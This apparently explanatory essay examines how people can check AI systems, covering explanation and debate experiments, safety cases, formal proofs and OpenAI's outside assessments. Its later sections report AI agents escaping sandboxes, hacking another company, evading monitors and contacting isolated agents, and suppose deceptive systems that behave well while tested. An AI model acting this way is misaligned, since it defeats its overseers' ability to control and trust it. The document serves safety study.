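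Explanations can therefore improve people's results without helping them catch mistakes. If the AI were right 90% of the time, these figures would give an overall accuracy of 67% without explanations and 71% with them. If it were right only 30% of the time, accuracy would be 49% either way. A company that tested its explanations on easy questions could conclude that they improve people's judgment when they only make people more trusting.

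Longer explanations may make this worse. In an experiment described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper suggests that readers mistake reading a fluent explanation for understanding it, as readers of easy science articles seem to do.

The content of the explanation matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked online workers to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The workers could search the web, and some also got help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups of workers saw different parts of the fact-checker's work.

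| What the workers saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations it had found | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with its reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |

Only the quotations improved accuracy overall, from 69% to 73%. They gave workers first-order reasons that they could weigh. The AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy enough when it was wrong to cancel the gain.

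The researchers also showed workers two explanations side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one arguing that it wasn't. This neither helped nor hurt, so workers may have ignored both explanations. It was a very limited form of debate, since neither side could answer the other.

As the workers became more practised, their unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The quotations then no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate than they were without help. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers would have to keep changing the help as people improve.

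Other results also favour explanations that point to something a person can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI systems answering questions together, and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgments with an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and it was difficult to give them any help that added to what the system had already told them.

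### Missing a text or missing the training

Most earlier experiments on aided judges kept the judges less informed by hiding a text from them. The research organisation Ought published a test in 2020 in which people evaluated arguments one step at a time, without following the whole argument. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short debates to help them answer reading-comprehension questions about a text they couldn't study in full, but the debates didn't make their answers more accurate.

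In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan's team found in 2024 that debates between strong AI systems also helped weaker judges in the same setup. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges that year on questions with no hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

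Debate may help people who lack a fact much more than it helps people who lack the training to use one. If a judge can't see the story and has to decide why a character left home, a debater can quote the sentence that gives the reason, and the judge will understand it immediately. She could have answered the question herself in an hour if she'd had the story. The driver at the bridge had the engineer's formula and still couldn't tell whether it applied.

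Carro and colleagues hid no text in their 2026 experiment, but they still asked simple questions about obscure facts. Each debate turn was at most 100 words long, which left little room for an obfuscated argument, so the experiment couldn't test how judges cope with one.

Researchers also need to know the right answers to grade the judges, so they can't directly test the questions people would most want help with, which no expert can answer yet. In a compromise known as sandwiching, non-experts attempt a task that is too hard for them with help from an AI system, and experts grade the result. This would come closer to the driver's problem if the non-experts lacked years of training rather than access to a text. But it would cost more, and researchers could still only test questions that experts can answer.

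The sessions were also short. Rahman's took about 11 minutes each, and judges gave their final answer straight away. Neither that study nor Carro's retested judges months later to see whether the correction had lasted, and Hackenburg's follow-up is a reason not to assume that it had.

Finally, the researchers chose the false claims that they told an AI system to defend, but a deceptive system could choose its own. If judges catch 95% of the false claims in an experiment, a system that could predict which 5% they would miss, and made only those claims, would never be caught.

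## What can people verify about the design of an AI system?

The researchers who tested human judges knew which answers were right. Nobody has an answer key for the AI systems that companies are building now, but people still have to decide whether to use them, regulate them or leave them running unattended. An AI design claim is a claim that an AI system, as built or trained, has some property, such as being safe in a given use. Suppose a company claims that its new system doesn't deceive people. Someone who asks why she should believe this might hear any of these reasons:

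- The system lied in only 12 of 10,000 test conversations.
- Nothing in its training rewarded it for lying.
- It won't lie next year, when a business puts it in charge of the accounts.

The company could be right about the tests and the training but wrong about the accounts. Each statement also needs a different kind of check.

| The claim is about | A layperson | An outside expert | The developer |
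|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | Can try a released system a few times | Can test a released system thoroughly, but needs permission for an unreleased one | Can run any test on any version |
| Code and training | Has to rely on testimony | Can inspect whatever the developer hands over | Has everything, but far more than anyone could read |
| Behaviour in new conditions | Can compare earlier predictions with what happened | Can look for gaps in the argument | Can imitate the new conditions and watch what the system does |

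A layperson can learn little about an AI system's rare behaviour from her own tests. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in 1.5% of test runs. Someone who repeated that test 20 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no escape attempts.

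Outside experts can verify much more about a system if it is public. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results.

Claims about code and training are harder to check than they sound. Most modern AI systems are neural networks. Developers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well in training, and those numbers determine what the system does. No line of code forbids lying, so someone could read the whole program and still not know whether the system lies. Readers of Thompson's clean source code didn't know about the secret password either, but with a neural network this can happen without anyone hiding anything.

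### Can the public judge an AI design?

People were arguing about this long before powerful AI systems existed. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2003) attacked a plan for safe AI from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research group. He expected corporations to build AIs that pursued profit, and governments to build AIs that pursued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests. The movement would have to win regulation like that for makers of cars and household chemicals, with an agency to monitor AI development. He also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.

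Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the next day with a list of six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, all of which he rejected (Yudkowsky, 2003). One was that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. He worried less about greed than about accidents, in which someone gets a definition wrong and builds a system that does something its makers never intended. He knew of no guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written the guidelines themselves. Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the general public.

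They were partly arguing about different claims. If a company says it trained a system to be honest but rewarded it for making sales, an inspector with the training records might find this out without any theory of intelligence. Car regulators similarly learn a lot by crashing cars into walls. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger when the inspector has to predict how a new kind of system will behave in conditions nobody has seen.

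But Yudkowsky's objection also counts against the institute's own plan, which relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers. If only people who understand a design deeply can recognise a safe one, the public can't tell which researchers have that understanding, and the researchers may be wrong about whether they have it. Yudkowsky admitted that his own theory was incomplete.

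### Arguments that could also support the opposite

Perhaps nobody needs to understand a whole design if many people can each judge a small part of the argument for it. *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft that its author has since set aside, develops this idea for future AI systems at least roughly as capable as people. It assumes that these systems will argue for whatever earns them the most points. The procedure would work roughly like this:

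1. An AI system writes a very rigorous argument for a claim, such as that a program does what its designers wanted. It breaks the argument into steps that a person could each judge in one sitting, ideally 3 to 30 minutes. The conclusions of some steps serve as assumptions in others, so the steps form a network.
2. Other systems predict what human reviewers would think of each step, including whether they would agree, how sure they would be and whether they would find the terms clear. Researchers can test such predictions by giving some steps to real people.
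3. A scoring rule turns these predictions into a score for the network. Agreement counts for more if it comes from reviewers who are hard to fool, and the rule can ban kinds of argument that tend to mislead people.
4. AI systems try to build a high-scoring network for the opposite claim. If they can, the rule has what the draft calls "wiggle room", and a high score is no longer a good reason to believe either claim.
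5. People tighten the rule, with help from AI systems, and try again.

The proposal uses predictions because there could be far too many steps for real people to review. If a network had 100,000 steps and each took 20 minutes to review, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work. Using predictions also means that people don't have to read text written by a system that might be good at manipulating them.

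Searching for a contradictory network could help with obfuscated arguments. If one system produces an argument that a program is safe and another can produce an equally good argument that it is unsafe, at least one of the arguments is wrong. People can then stop trusting that kind of argument without finding the mistake.

This search would also catch some omissions, as an opponent in a debate would, but only if the rival system could identify what was missing and reviewers accepted that it mattered. Suppose the reviewers were engineers trained to leave gusset plates out of load ratings. The prediction systems might correctly predict that the reviewers would reject any argument that depended on gusset plates. Only the argument for safety would score well, so the rule would have no wiggle room even though the conclusion was false.

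Tightening the rule could even make omissions worse. A rule that allowed only logic and computer code would allow few contradictions, but it would also exclude an argument about rust.

Steps that depend on each other cause a different problem. One of the draft's unfinished notes suggests looking at how many ways a network proves the same thing, since there are hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose three lines of argument all conclude that a system won't deceive people, and each is 80% likely to be sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is

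1 − 0.2³ ≈ 99%

Now suppose that all three arguments use the same definition of "deceive", which has a 90% chance of covering what people care about, and that the 80% applies only if it does. The chance falls to 0.9 × 0.992, or about 89%, and adding more arguments that use that definition cannot raise it above 90%. A reviewer who sees one step at a time cannot see how much depends on that definition. The scoring rule could account for this only if somebody had worked out which steps would fail together.

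The draft reports no experiments and lists several demanding requirements. For example, the AI systems would have to be securely contained, and the prediction systems mustn't be overconfident. The author compares the idea to geoengineering, which people can study while also cutting emissions.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The argument-network proposal, like debate, relies on people being able to check work that they couldn't have produced. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave an example in which they can't in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse such designs, they give up many things that AI could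 do for them.

Christiano hoped that people could avoid this choice by getting help from AI. At first the AI system is weak, so a person can judge its work. Once it is about as capable as a person, several copies of it help the person train it further. The person and the copies together should always be smarter than the system they are training, so they should be able to understand its arguments. The plan depends on each version honestly helping to train the next. Copies of one system will probably share its blind spots, so their agreement may add little evidence.

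The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks Christiano is much too optimistic about how well people can check things. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he expects that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to fix. He didn't notice these flaws when shopping because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturers had no reason to fix them. He expects that when people ask AI systems to work out how to make AI safe, they will miss flaws in the answers for the same reason.

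One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features they hadn't noticed. Neither the reader nor the person they replied to had done a survey. Somebody could pick 50 household objects at random and investigate each one, but this would be a lot of work.

Wentworth had made a similar argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), and a reader, Jonathan Paulson, objected that it proved too much. He argued that Tim Cook, then the head of Apple, couldn't have designed an iPhone by himself, and that the head of Boeing couldn't design a modern plane. No single person fully understands most of the products people use, but the products work fairly well anyway.

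Wentworth answered that a leader needs to be able to do any given piece of the work, but not all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs could more or less do this for the iPhone and that Tim Cook couldn't. He thought Boeing probably had nobody like Jobs, and that its planes were therefore probably much worse than they could be. But he granted that Boeing can make planes. Passengers only need a plane that gets them there safely, not the best possible one, so this example supports Paulson more than Wentworth.

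Wentworth argues more convincingly that outsourcing often works because experts can judge each other. Placebos easily fool patients, he says, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work. Patients therefore benefit from checks they couldn't carry out themselves. But such checks require a profession that already knows how to recognise bad work, and AI safety research is much younger than medicine.

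### What quick feedback does for phones and aircraft

Another reader of Wentworth's 2023 post, who uses the name DirectedEvolution, pointed out that a product can be easy to judge even if it is hard to make. Engineers found the iPhone hard to design, but anyone could see that it made calls and played music. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the moon even if he didn't understand rockets. But Louis XV of France couldn't have bought a smallpox vaccine with all his money, because nobody at the time had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

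Feedback helps people even if they can't judge the maker. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. He didn't know how to program and couldn't have told beforehand which programmers were competent, but he noticed that the app was slow and full of bugs. He lost some money and could try again.

Feedback about aircraft safety comes more slowly because aircraft rarely crash. But airlines make millions of flights a year, investigators study the crashes, and manufacturers fix the faults that investigators find. Passengers today benefit from decades of this work. The process works because everyone else can still learn from each accident, however terrible it is.

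People may have to act on a claim about how an AI system will behave in new conditions before they get any useful feedback on it. The conditions may not exist yet, as with the system that will run the accounts next year. A deceptive system might also behave well while it thinks people are testing it. And tests can easily miss rare failures. A system that lies in 0.3% of conversations has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without a lie. At 10 million conversations a day, it would lie in about 30,000 of them. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

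Developers can get feedback by releasing a system, then fix problems as they appear. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment". David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned and criticised this approach in an essay in *The Atlantic*. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wants safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's argument depends on how bad the next failure could be. Trial and error works for testing the uncle's app, but not for finding out whether a particle accelerator will destroy the earth.

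### Safety cases

Where feedback would come too late, people have to rely more on argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries with dangerous equipment have long used safety cases, and some AI researchers want developers to write them too.

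OpenAI took up the idea after hundreds of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become more complex in unforeseen ways as their abilities grow.

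A simple safety case might claim that agents in training won't attack outside computers, because the sandbox has no internet connection and a monitor watches for attempts to get out. Suppose one attempt in 100 gets past the sandbox and the monitor misses one in 10. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. But an agent clever enough to get out of the sandbox may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor misses half the attempts that get past the sandbox, one in 200 succeeds unnoticed. Because the argument is written down, a reader can ask where the one in 10 came from, and whether anyone measured it on agents that had already got past the sandbox.

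OpenAI's guidelines also cover the step that failed at Fern Hollow, responding to a warning. Under the guidelines, training should stop automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A layperson could reasonably ask how often that has happened.

According to the same report, several senior managers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. These managers know far more than the public does, but they work for the company that wants to train the model. In Britain, by contrast, a regulator has to accept an oil platform's safety case before the company can operate it.

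The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI followed them fully. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he worries about the habit of listing risks one by one, and doubts that the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also like a model's attempts to misbehave to count as incidents, even if something stops them.

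His worry about lists is another case of the problem of omissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that teams of the company's strongest models now try to contact agents from which they are supposed to be isolated. That is a sensible test to add after hundreds of agents coordinated an attack, but OpenAI still has to anticipate what will go wrong next. The September guidelines also left some things out deliberately. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

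A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case mostly as paperwork.

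### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write an argument more strictly in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is so detailed that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step against fixed rules of logic. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs.

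Lean's kernel solves the problem of long chains because it applies the same rules to every step. A reader doesn't need to trust the model or follow the proof, because she can run the check on her own computer. The kernel could have a bug, or someone could have tampered with it, as Thompson did with his compiler. But she can compare its result with those of other, independent programs that check Lean proofs.

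Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means what the manuscript's title claims. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every prime number between 24 and 28 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no primes in that range. A theorem that every AI system meeting certain conditions is honest would be empty in the same way if no system could meet those conditions.

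Mistakes can also come from the definitions. Lean's usual subtraction for the natural numbers makes 3 − 5 equal to 0, because those numbers don't include −2. Someone who forgot this could prove a different theorem from the one she meant to prove.

Checking the statement takes a mathematician far less work than checking the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. A layperson can usually run the kernel but can't read the statement. Running the kernel gives her an excellent first-order reason to believe that the proof is valid, but she has only testimony that it proves something interesting. She has less evidence for the manuscripts without formal proofs, and OpenAI warned that those manuscripts could contain errors.

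Mathematical proofs would make claims about AI design much easier to verify if anyone knew how to state those claims formally. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, one participant imagined receiving a proof that a particular fridge was the best one for him, given his long-term values. He couldn't have verified it, because he didn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof described them correctly. He expected similar trouble with computer code, since stating exactly what he wanted from a program could take as much work as writing it. The claim that an AI system won't deceive anyone would be at least as hard to state formally.

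Developers can already prove narrower claims, such as that a small piece of software never uses memory it shouldn't. These are claims about what the code contains. To conclude anything about how a system will behave in the world, developers must also make assumptions about the world, and the kernel can't check those. It would have accepted the engineer's calculation for the 20-metre bridge if someone had entered the lorry as the only load.

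### What outside assessors can tell the public

A layperson who can't inspect an AI system can read a report by someone who has. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they spent six days at the company in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This was a small practical test of Christiano's hope that AI assistants would help people oversee AI, and it didn't go especially well.

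In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by Mowshowitz, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, and they will assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developers:

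- Training didn't give models an incentive for it.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- People could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can look for evidence about the first three claims in training data, test results and internal records. The claim about detection is harder to check, because it also has to hold for subversion that nobody has seen yet.

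Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

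Critics said that these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group. She objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI must approve in advance which employees they talk to. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms inadequate. They have a grievance, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but anyone can compare the published terms with the promise.

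More importantly, Mowshowitz noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Similarly, nobody could have learned about the missing repairs at Fern Hollow just by reading the inspection rules. An assessor who could read employees' messages might see whether they act on safety alerts.

When the reports come out, the public will have to take them as testimony. How much a favourable report should reassure a reader depends on how likely she would have been to hear bad news. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. If the assessors would find such a problem half the time and could publish it in four cases out of five, she would hear about it 40% of the time. A report with no bad news should then raise her confidence that there is no problem from 50% to

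0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63%

If they would find nine in ten problems and could always publish what they found, her confidence should rise to 91%. She can't measure these rates, but she can get some idea of them from the terms of access, which she can read without any knowledge of AI.

OpenAI has since proposed rules for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. They would base the levels partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI published its models' perplexity to help establish a common measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, and outsiders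 can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the levels.
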